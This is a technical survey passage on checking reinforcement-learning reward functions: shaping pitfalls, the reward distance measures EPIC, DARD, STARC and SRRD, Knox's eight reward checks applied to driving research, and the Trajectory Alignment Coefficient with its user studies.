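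| Behaviour | Original reward | With a bonus of 3 for moving forwards | With potentials 0, 3, 6, 9, and 9 at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip between 1 and 2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus, each round trip adds 1 to the agent's total reward. After 107 round trips, the agent has collected more than it would by going straight to the goal, and it can continue. The potentials also add 3 for each of these forward steps but subtract 3 on the way back, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did originally. Going straight to the goal has a return of 106 under both rewards, so a designer who looked only at successful runs would see no difference between them.

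Discounting makes the danger harder to predict. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 3, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal is worth 103, so the bonus does no harm. With a bonus of 5, the values are 151 and 109, so the agent never reaches the goal. Designers who use potential-based shaping don't need this calculation, provided they include γ in the formula. Without γ, the shaping reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) adds 3 on the way out and subtracts only 0.99 × 3 on the way back after discounting, which leaves a gain of 0.03 per loop. That gain is too small to matter here because each step has a penalty of 1, but it might matter in a task where steps have no penalty.

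Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that were not potential-based. The shaping that Knox and colleagues found in research on driving may have the same problem. If a car gets a bonus for every moment it spends in the centre of its lane, it can collect a larger total bonus by driving slowly.

### EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping

Once we know which changes to a reward function are harmless, we can ignore them when measuring how much two reward functions differ. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), by Gleave and colleagues, does this without training an agent. It removes potential-based shaping from both reward functions, then computes a distance from 0 to 1 based on how well the results correlate.

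To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces the reward for each transition from s to s′ with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ independent. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. Shaping that raises the reward for entering s′ by γΦ(s′) also lowers every reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the first average cancels the increase. The second average cancels −Φ(s) in the same way, and the constant removes what is left.

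A small example shows the cancellation. On each step, an agent chooses whether to be in room X or room Y next. The reward is 1 for ending the step in Y, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. A shaped copy of this reward uses the potentials Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10. All four transitions have equal weight.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped copy | Either reward after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
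| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | +5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | −5 | −4 | 0.5 |

In the shaped copy, leaving X earns 3 on average, leaving Y earns −7, and the overall average is −2. The reward for the step from X to Y therefore becomes 6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, the same as for the original reward.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The correlation is 1 if one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other plus a constant. For the shaped copy, ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Without the cleaning, ρ would be 0.51 and the distance 0.49. For the original reward and its negative, ρ = −1 and the distance is 1. Rewards with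 no linear relationship have a distance of about 0.71.

EPIC also separates the rewards from the three-trajectory example. Suppose entering states A, B and C earns 10, 5 and 0 under one reward function and 10, 0 and 5 under the other. With equal weights, ρ = 0.5 and the distance is 0.5, even though both rewards make A the best place to be. Gleave and colleagues give a similar case on a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff. Two of their rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, under one of them it does better to take a penalty of 1 and stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between these two rewards is 0.27. An observer who watched agents only on the grid without slipping would have judged them equivalent.

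The distance also limits regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies under rewards A and B, then using π_B instead of π_A loses at most 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D/(1 − γ) as measured by reward A. Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ reflects the size of the rewards, and K measures how badly the sample under-represents the transitions these policies use. As D goes to zero, so does the regret, but the bound can be very loose. On the 4 × 4 Hungry-Thirsty grid, a uniform sample guarantees only that K is at most 24,576, the number of combinations of state, action and next state. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then about 39 million times the distance times the size of the rewards. No policy can lose more than 100 under the sparse reward, so the distance would have to be a few millionths or less for the bound to rule anything out. A sample closer to what the policies do gives a smaller K, but the theorem is better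 seen as a reason to expect less regret as the distance shrinks than as a way to calculate a safe threshold.

The trend holds in experiments. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for a maze in which a simulated point has to get around a wall, and trained agents on each. Rewards learned by regression and from preferences had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Their agents scored about −5.5 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on it directly. The other two rewards, inferred from an expert's behaviour, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. The distances also separated the good rewards from the bad ones in a second maze, where the wall was moved so that a policy from the first maze would run into it.

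### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's averages include transitions between all pairs of states, including impossible ones. This is deliberate, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But it is a problem when a reward model is learned from data. For example, a household robot never teleports across a room, so the model has no examples of teleporting to learn from, and EPIC's averages include the arbitrary reward it assigns.

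Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It keeps the correlation step but changes the averages to

E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where a model of the environment supplies S′ as a possible next state after s, and S″ as a possible next state after s′. The shaping still cancels. The first two averages now use only transitions that the model considers possible. The last one can still pair states that do not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

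Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They fitted a neural network to the shaped true reward, and agents trained on the network did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The network's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC, about the same as an unrelated reward's, but only 0.03 under DARD. In a simulation with a robot arm, agents scored 82 when trained on a reward learned by regression and 33 when trained on one learned from preferences. The regression reward was correctly rated closer to the true reward under DARD, but farther from it under EPIC.

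DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and it only makes sense if the environment will stay roughly the same. It also does badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, such as when a robot takes very short steps and its reward is minus the distance to a goal. Noise in the reward model can then be much larger than the differences DARD compares.

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD still counts impossible transitions. In their counterexample, an agent moves around a cycle of three states whatever action it takes. Two reward functions are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both, yet the DARD distance between the two reward functions is positive. Also, nobody has shown that a small DARD distance guarantees small regret.

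### STARC and regret bounds in both directions

*STARC* stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of distances for a fixed environment. Like EPIC, they remove potential-based shaping, but they also remove S′-redistribution. They then divide each reward by a measure of its size and take the distance between the results. The example that Skalse and colleagues recommend for practical use picks any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and replaces each reward with the average over next states S′ of

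R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where V(s) is the return that π can expect from s. This is how much better or worse action a is than what π would do on average. In the two-room example, choosing rooms at random gives V = 1 in both rooms. Choosing Y then has a value of 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and choosing X has −0.5, the same numbers as before. In the two-door example, both rewards give the same average, so their distance is 0.

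The regret bounds cover any two policies, not just the best ones. Let R₁ be the true reward, R₂ the substitute, and J₁ and J₂ the average returns under each. Suppose training on R₂ moves an agent from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true loss satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible policies. The constant U is the same for all pairs of rewards in that environment. This upper bound applies wherever training starts and stops. They also prove a lower bound. For some pair of policies that R₂ ranks in this way, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), with L another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly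 when the rewards rank all policies alike. (A pair of rewards can avoid such losses altogether without ranking all policies alike only if one of them is indifferent between all policies, which makes "unhackable" rewards so rare.)

EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for certain impossible jumps, and on possible steps one is the negative of the other. If all transitions are sampled equally, the jumps dominate the correlation and the distance is close to 0, yet the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The EPIC bound still holds because it is proportional to the size of the rewards, but a bound in the thousands is too loose to be useful when the best and worst policies differ by only 2.

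Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. EPIC's lack of a lower bound therefore does not make it simply a worse version of STARC, which has one because it fixes the environment. A designer who knows where the agent will operate should prefer STARC, but a STARC distance of zero does not guarantee that two rewards will still agree if the environment changes, as when the doors in the earlier example are repaired.

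In practice, STARC distances track regret moderately better than EPIC and DARD do. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance. The correlation also depended on how size was measured, and it fell to 0.05 for one combination that used EPIC's cleaning step.

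The distance is harder to measure in larger environments, where both it and V have to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, when the correct value is 0. A reward with a second, less valuable target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negated reward at 1.71. The order is right, but a designer who computed only the first distance would reject the shaped copy, even though it is a perfect substitute for the true reward.

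### How the sample of transitions changes the answer

All of these distances depend on which transitions are used to compare the rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. It matches the true reward of their maze except near one spot, far from the goal and behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using transitions from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

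| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True score of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The random agent rarely reaches the spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so both samples make Mirage look like the best of the three. An agent trained on it performs very badly. The mixture works because the expert often gets around the wall and the random moves then lead away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, but they built Mirage themselves and knew which spot the sample had to reach. Training an agent on the reward can reveal such a spot without that knowledge, because the agent searches for the highest reward.

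Missing transitions also interfere with the removal of shaping. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that an agent moving one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid can make fewer than 400 different transitions, while a full table of state pairs has 10,000 entries even before counting actions. They shaped one reward in 1,000 random ways and computed EPIC's cleaned value for a single transition each time. With all transitions available, the value was always the same. Its standard deviation was 2.8 with a third of transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing. The original reward was only 1 per step, so what remained was mostly shaping.

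The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over states that follow one another in the sample. This leaves some potentials uncancelled, so it adds four more averages to remove them. In the worst case, the remaining shaping, measured relative to the reward, is a third as large as with EPIC and half as large as with DARD. The proof assumes that the sample contains practically all the transitions that follow the environment's own dynamics, which is a strong assumption for a method designed for missing data. The experiments don't depend on that assumption. On a 20 × 20 grid where only moves to neighbouring cells were possible, EPIC was almost as bad at recognising a shaped copy of a reward as a comparison that didn't try to remove shaping, while SRRD did much better.

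The version of STARC that uses V doesn't need a table of all state pairs. Skalse and colleagues think estimating V takes little computation, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that it can take about as much as training an agent, which the distances were meant to avoid. Estimating V only requires evaluating one fixed policy, so the designer doesn't have to search for a good one or risk blaming the reward when that search fails. Whether this also saves much time probably depends on the environment.

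### What the distances are good for without a true reward

Measuring how far a reward function is from the true reward requires having the true reward. Benchmarks usually include one, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available elsewhere. A designer who could already write down a reward that ranks all behaviour correctly would need a substitute only to make learning faster.

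Substitute rewards differ from the reference by more than shaping often enough to be worth checking, as the Hungry-Thirsty grid shows. Suppose the reference is the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] and the substitute is Singh and colleagues' dense reward [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. If all locations and all four combinations of hunger and thirst have equal weight, the correlation is 0.91 and the EPIC distance is 0.21, so the dense reward is not just a shaped copy. For example, when the agent isn't hungry, the dense reward gives it twice as much for being thirsty as for not being thirsty. A reward of [0, 1, 0.9, 0.9], which makes it best to stay at the water and never eat, has a distance of 0.50. The distances rank the two substitutes sensibly, but they measure how closely a reward matches the intended one, not how well an agent learns from it. The sparse reward, at 0, therefore ranks ahead of the dense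 one, even though the dense one trained better agents on the original grid.

If the true reward exists but takes a lot of work to consult, for example because experts have to score each transition, a designer can fit a stand-in reward to a limited number of scores. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. If those two distances are 0.10 and 0.05, the candidate is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The stand-in's distance from the true reward is hard to estimate, because the estimate has to come from the same limited set of scores.

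When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several reward models with different techniques or data and grouping them by distance. They expect larger groups to be more likely to be correct, since several methods produced similar rewards. This works only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. If all the models learn from people who judge a robot by video, their rewards may all ignore how hard it presses on a patient's arm, and the models will then be grouped together despite the shared error. Disagreement is more informative, because two models that are far apart can't both be right.

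Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances between rewards to identify agents, which requires no correct reward. They inferred rewards from different agents' behaviour or assigned them by hand, then matched each new reward to an agent using its nearest neighbours. Across seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of reward, SRRD was more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24, counting only statistically significant differences. The improvements were often small. For rewards inferred from the hospital records by one method, accuracy was 63% with SRRD, 61% with EPIC and 57% without removing shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues also propose using distances to screen candidate rewards before training, or to detect when a reward-learning algorithm's output has stopped changing. The second use could save computation, but it would not show that the reward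 is good, because an algorithm can settle on a wrong one.

When nobody can write down the true reward function, we have to check a proposed one against something other than a reward function, such as a person's ranking of trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses such a ranking.

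## Checking a reward against people's judgements of outcomes

Designers can test a reward function against people's judgements of outcomes. Almost everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one, even though few people could write a reward function for driving. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, in the same order as the person the task is for. This test requires the person's ranking but, unlike EPIC and STARC, does not require a true reward function.

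Knox illustrates the definition with a grid on which an agent should reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. A reward of −1 per step is aligned, because the return is minus the number of steps. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal is misaligned for the same reason as the bonus that kept the simulated bicycle riding in circles. A third reward gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. It works only if the designer is right about which steps lead to the goal, and it fails if someone moves the goal. Knox therefore advises designers to measure outcomes instead of rewarding ways to achieve them, and to choose rewards whose return has a plain meaning, such as the time taken to reach the goal or the probability of winning.

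### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for finding common mistakes in a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows a flaw, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | How a reward fails it | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It rewards ways of behaving, and nothing guarantees that this leaves the task unchanged | a flaw |
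| Preference order | People agree that one trajectory is better than another, but its return is lower | a flaw |
| Risk tolerance | It makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse | a flaw |
| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable that raises their return | a flaw |
| Missing attributes | It ignores an outcome that people care about | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two of its terms measure the same outcome | a warning |
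| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted it until trained agents did well | a warning |
| Incomplete description | The published account omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step | a warning |

Shaping has its own check because it can make an agent behave worse while its return goes up. Real outcomes can also conflict, as when a car has to burn fuel to avoid a collision, but if both are weighted correctly, trading some of one for more of the other to raise the return improves the result overall. This doesn't hold for a penalty on changing lanes, because nobody cares about lane changes for their own sake, and the penalty discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which rewarding a means even slightly leads to very poor performance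 on the true reward.

In the loophole check, the designer takes an undesirable trajectory from a trained agent, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the bad version has the higher return, as it would have with the bicycle's bonus, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

A reward for progress that omits passenger comfort is missing an attribute, and it may produce a car that accelerates and brakes harshly. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty are partly redundant because both count damage to the car. The designer can't fix this by simply deleting one, because only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair-cost penalty covers ordinary wear.

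Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in reward design in two cases. Designers may tune shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when watching an agent teaches them something new about what the task should be. Otherwise, they may be fitting the reward to one algorithm. Later experiments with experts confirmed this danger.

### What the checks found in research on driving

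Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. These included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving research venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

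Thirteen rewards clearly contained shaping, and two more arguably did. Some rewards discouraged using the turn signal or steering anything but straight ahead, and one gave a bonus for overtaking. Eight of the 13 came from the ten papers studied closely. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one mentioned a harmful effect, which was that its car always tried to stay in the centre of the track. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their reward used trial and error.

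Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, because a crash seemed impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the drive that ends in a crash a higher return than staying parked.

One reward used with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car moves completely into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 for a collision that destroys the car, if total damage counts as 1. The collision penalty equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Suppose a car covers half of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 km/h and crashes in the opposite lane. Its return is 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car gets 0.

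The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates for this reward and four others.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The results it derives from this return match −2,342.)

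The roundabout reward subtracts 10 for a collision, but it also adds points for speed ten times a second. At 5 metres per second, the car gets 4.9 points each time, enough to offset the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. The reward for city driving with a motion planner penalises the parked car for being slower than a target speed and for running out of time.

Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although most of the papers used it in training. The seven rewards would still fail with discounting, because it reduces the penalty for a crash at the end of a drive more than the earlier rewards for speed or progress. The calculations also rely on guesses about speeds and route lengths, but most of the gaps are far too wide for better guesses to close. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Without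 it, six of the eight remaining rewards, all for ordinary driving, fail.

The agents in these papers did not necessarily learn to crash on purpose, because a car that arrives earns even more than one that crashes halfway. A perfectly trained agent would therefore try to avoid collisions. The wrong order matters when the agent can't drive safely yet, or when conditions are so bad that it should not set off. It is also hard to tell whether the reward caused the collisions, because only three of the eight closely studied papers with shaping reported the agents' returns.

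### How many crashes a reward allows

The rewards for the intersection and the crowd rank a crash below staying parked, but they might still allow far too much risk. By the continuity axiom, some gamble between crashing and arriving is exactly as good as parking. The indifference point is the probability p of arriving in that gamble:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the return. Consider again the reward that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. Setting 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p) gives p = 5/6. A car that crashes on almost one trip in six therefore still has a higher expected return if it drives than if it stays parked. The penalty of 50 looks severe next to a reward of 10, but few people would get into such a car.

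To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert p into distance per crash:

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. For p = 5/6, this gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 route lengths, so a car that makes 10-kilometre trips breaks even at one crash every 55 kilometres.

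For the intersection, p is 0.835 and the route is about 20 metres long, so the break-even distance is 0.11 kilometres per crash. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and the route is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. Under all nine rewards, a car that drives as safely as those teenagers would score at least as well by driving as by parking.

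The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and average over all kinds of road, whereas crowds and intersections are probably more dangerous than most. But these differences would have to amount to a factor of 2,000 to explain the gap between the human figures and even the most cautious of the nine rewards.

A designer can also choose a break-even distance and calculate the crash penalty from it. If arriving is worth 10, parking is worth 0 and trips are 10 kilometres long, a break-even distance of 2,000 kilometres requires a crash to have a return of −10 × (2,000/10 − 0.5) = −1,995, which is 40 times the original penalty. Knox and colleagues assume that being drunk makes a crash 37 times as likely, so matching sober drivers of the same age requires a return of about −74,000.

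The learning algorithm can undo such a penalty. Knox warns about clipping, in which an algorithm moves any reward outside a fixed range to the nearest limit to keep training stable. If the range is −1 to 1, rewards of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision become 1 and −1. The car then earns more reward on average by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashes on almost half its trips.

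Lotteries can expose other mistakes. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. One taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both complete half the route on average, so this reward ranks them equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Comparing single trips might not have revealed the problem, since the reward ranks going halfway above staying put and below arriving, which seems reasonable.

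When a reward combines many outcomes, checking each weight against lotteries takes a lot of work. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure derived from small reductions in the risk of death. But a passenger's fright has no obvious price, and Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent on a reward measured in money.

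### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single wrong pair proves that a reward is flawed, but a designer choosing between two flawed rewards also needs to know which is closer to what people want. Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It builds on work by Knox and MacGlashan, whose methods detect whether a reward is misaligned but do not measure how badly.

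A person first ranks some trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same ones by their expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

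For driving, a person would rank arriving first, parking second and crashing last. The CARLA reward also ranks arriving first, but it ranks crashing above parking. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so σ = (2 − 1)/√(3 × 3) = 0.33. If a reward ranked arriving first but gave parking and crashing the same return, σ would be 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

The score depends heavily on what the person ranks. The reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing puts the three outcomes in the right order and scores 1. Muslimani and colleagues then add the driver that crashes on one trip in ten, which this reward wrongly ranks above parking. One of the six pairs is now wrong, so the score falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A driver that crashes on one trip in five would not have revealed the problem, because its expected return is −2, which correctly puts it below parking.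 Only lotteries with a crash rate below the break-even point of one in six show that this reward ranks risky driving too high.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes the coefficient if the items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. If these distributions differ, shaping can reverse a pair's order. The proof assumes trajectories never end. With finite episodes, even adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking, because longer episodes include the constant more times.

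Muslimani and colleagues took trajectories from partly trained agents to cover varied behaviour, with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-scoring trajectories. They tested how many trajectories they needed by computing the coefficient for 54 rewards on the Hungry-Thirsty grid, using small sets of trajectories and a full set of 1,200. The average correlation with the coefficients from the full set was 0.83 for 12 trajectories and 0.98 for 100.

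Designers will care more about whether the coefficient predicts how good the trained agent will be. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested this in a racing game. They had a language model write many rewards, trained an agent on each and asked a model that can interpret video which agents drove better. They then checked whether the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred agent. The coefficient was clearly better than guessing only when computed from about 100 or more comparisons. Their own system had collected at most 40 per run, so they concluded that using the coefficient to filter rewards had probably not helped much. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 comparisons, so the two studies' requirements are closer than they first appear.

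### Whether the coefficient helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in sessions of about 90 minutes. The participants learned the rules of the Hungry-Thirsty grid, played it and saw 12 trajectories that a "domain expert" had supposedly ranked. They then compared pairs of rewards and tried to pick the one in each pair that better matched the expert's ranking.

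Each participant chose between two reward functions four times under each of three conditions. In the first condition, they saw only the reward functions, the trajectories and the expert's ranking. The second added each reward's coefficient, and the third also added a plot showing where the reward's ranking of trajectories differed from the expert's. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the true task metric than agents trained on the other one. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms and many settings to avoid relying on one algorithm.

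| | Reward only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload (1 to 7, lower is better) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The coefficient raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, a relative increase of 41%, which is the figure in the abstract. The differences in success and workload were statistically significant, but those in time were not. Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than guessing, though three made no mistakes. In the final survey, 82% said that one of the conditions with the coefficient gave the most useful information. Most preferred the version with the plot, and some found the number alone too condensed.

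The conditions were unusually favourable. The expert's ranking came from the true task metric, so it contained no errors, and the reported times do not include the work of ranking. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward was also very bad, and agents trained on it averaged only one or two steps without hunger, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that the coefficient helps people avoid terrible rewards, but provides little evidence on whether it helps them choose between two decent ones.

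Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners a harder task. Eleven new participants set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. One researcher acted as the expert and compared pairs of video clips. All participants saw 15 of these comparisons, with the returns of both trajectories in each. Six participants also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

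Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the second group had only five people. In a group that small, an average of 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One lucky or skilled participant could therefore change the result a lot. Participants reported 30% less workload with the coefficient, but the task was still slow, taking an average of 44 weight changes with it and 50 without.

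Muslimani and colleagues then had an algorithm set the weights. The coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, so it is hard to optimise. They replaced it with the average of y · tanh(α(G(A) − G(B))), where y is 1 if the expert preferred trajectory A and −1 if the expert preferred B. As α grows, this approaches the ordinary coefficient. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed successfully 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards people had tuned with the coefficient. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward landed successfully 100% of the time. If a designer or an algorithm has tuned a reward to fit a set of comparisons, its score on those comparisons is no longer an independent test, so the designer should check it on new ones.

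### Objections to relying on people's rankings

The definition of an aligned reward assumes there is one ranking to match, but passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things from a car. In the Gran Turismo study, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of racing agents and agreed only 78.5% of the time. If there are no ties, a reward that matched one of them perfectly would have a coefficient of about 0.785 − 0.215 = 0.57 when checked against another. A coefficient of 0.57 may therefore be as good as anyone can expect on some tasks, but it would be alarming if the disagreements were about crashes.

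Combining people's rankings does not always help, because the majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three trajectories from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majority preferences, and the best possible coefficient is 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the human ranking contains no cycles, and they leave the case of several experts to future work.

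Knox and colleagues avoid most of this by using only pairs on which people agree, and their driving review shows that even one such pair can reveal a lot about a reward. *DriveJudge* (2026), which evaluates a driving metric by how often it picks the trajectory people prefer, also discards ambiguous cases and keeps 862 clear ones. A reward that passes this kind of test has no obvious errors, but its designer still has to decide whose interests count when they conflict.

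People may also be unable to rank long or complicated trajectories. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some of the eight checks are impractical to do by hand for driving, especially checking whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. It recommends automatic checks, starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Such a program can find situations that nobody thought of, but something still has to determine which outcome is better.

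Many checks don't require anyone to watch a whole drive, though. Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns from short descriptions such as "crashes halfway" and "stays parked", without specifying every state and action. The same approach works for trajectories that nobody has recorded, and some methods learn rewards from such imagined trajectories. Short descriptions also keep attention on outcomes. Someone watching a video may prefer the car that stays in the centre of its lane simply because this looks like good driving, and would then be confusing means with ends in the ranking, which is the mistake the shaping check is supposed to catch.

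Random mistakes are less of a problem than shared misconceptions. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows, their learning method has the same best solution with noisy rankings as with correct ones, provided each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. If most viewers make the same mistake about a pair, this condition fails, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the mistake.

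A reward can also have a high coefficient despite a disastrous error. Suppose a person ranks 100 trajectories, and a reward puts them in the same order except that it moves the worst one to the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so the coefficient is 0.96. But an agent that learns to maximise this reward will choose the worst trajectory. The coefficient is still high because it gives every pair the same weight, including the pairs that determine which trajectory has the highest return.

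This is a good reason not to treat the coefficient as proof that a reward is safe. The designer should look at which pairs the reward orders wrongly, as participants could with the plot, and should reject a reward for a single serious mistake near the top of its ranking. The designer can also train an agent, add its trajectories to the set and have people rank them again, so that each round includes the highest-reward behaviour the agent found. This requires some of the training that the check otherwise avoids, but a quick check beforehand can still eliminate many bad rewards.

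The last objection is that with a large crash penalty, the agent may learn to stay parked and never gain the experience it needs to drive well. With a penalty of 1,995 for a crash and a reward of 10 for arriving, a beginner that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of about −990, while a parked car gets 0. Driving becomes worthwhile only once the agent crashes on fewer than one trip in about 200, compared with one in six for a penalty of 50.

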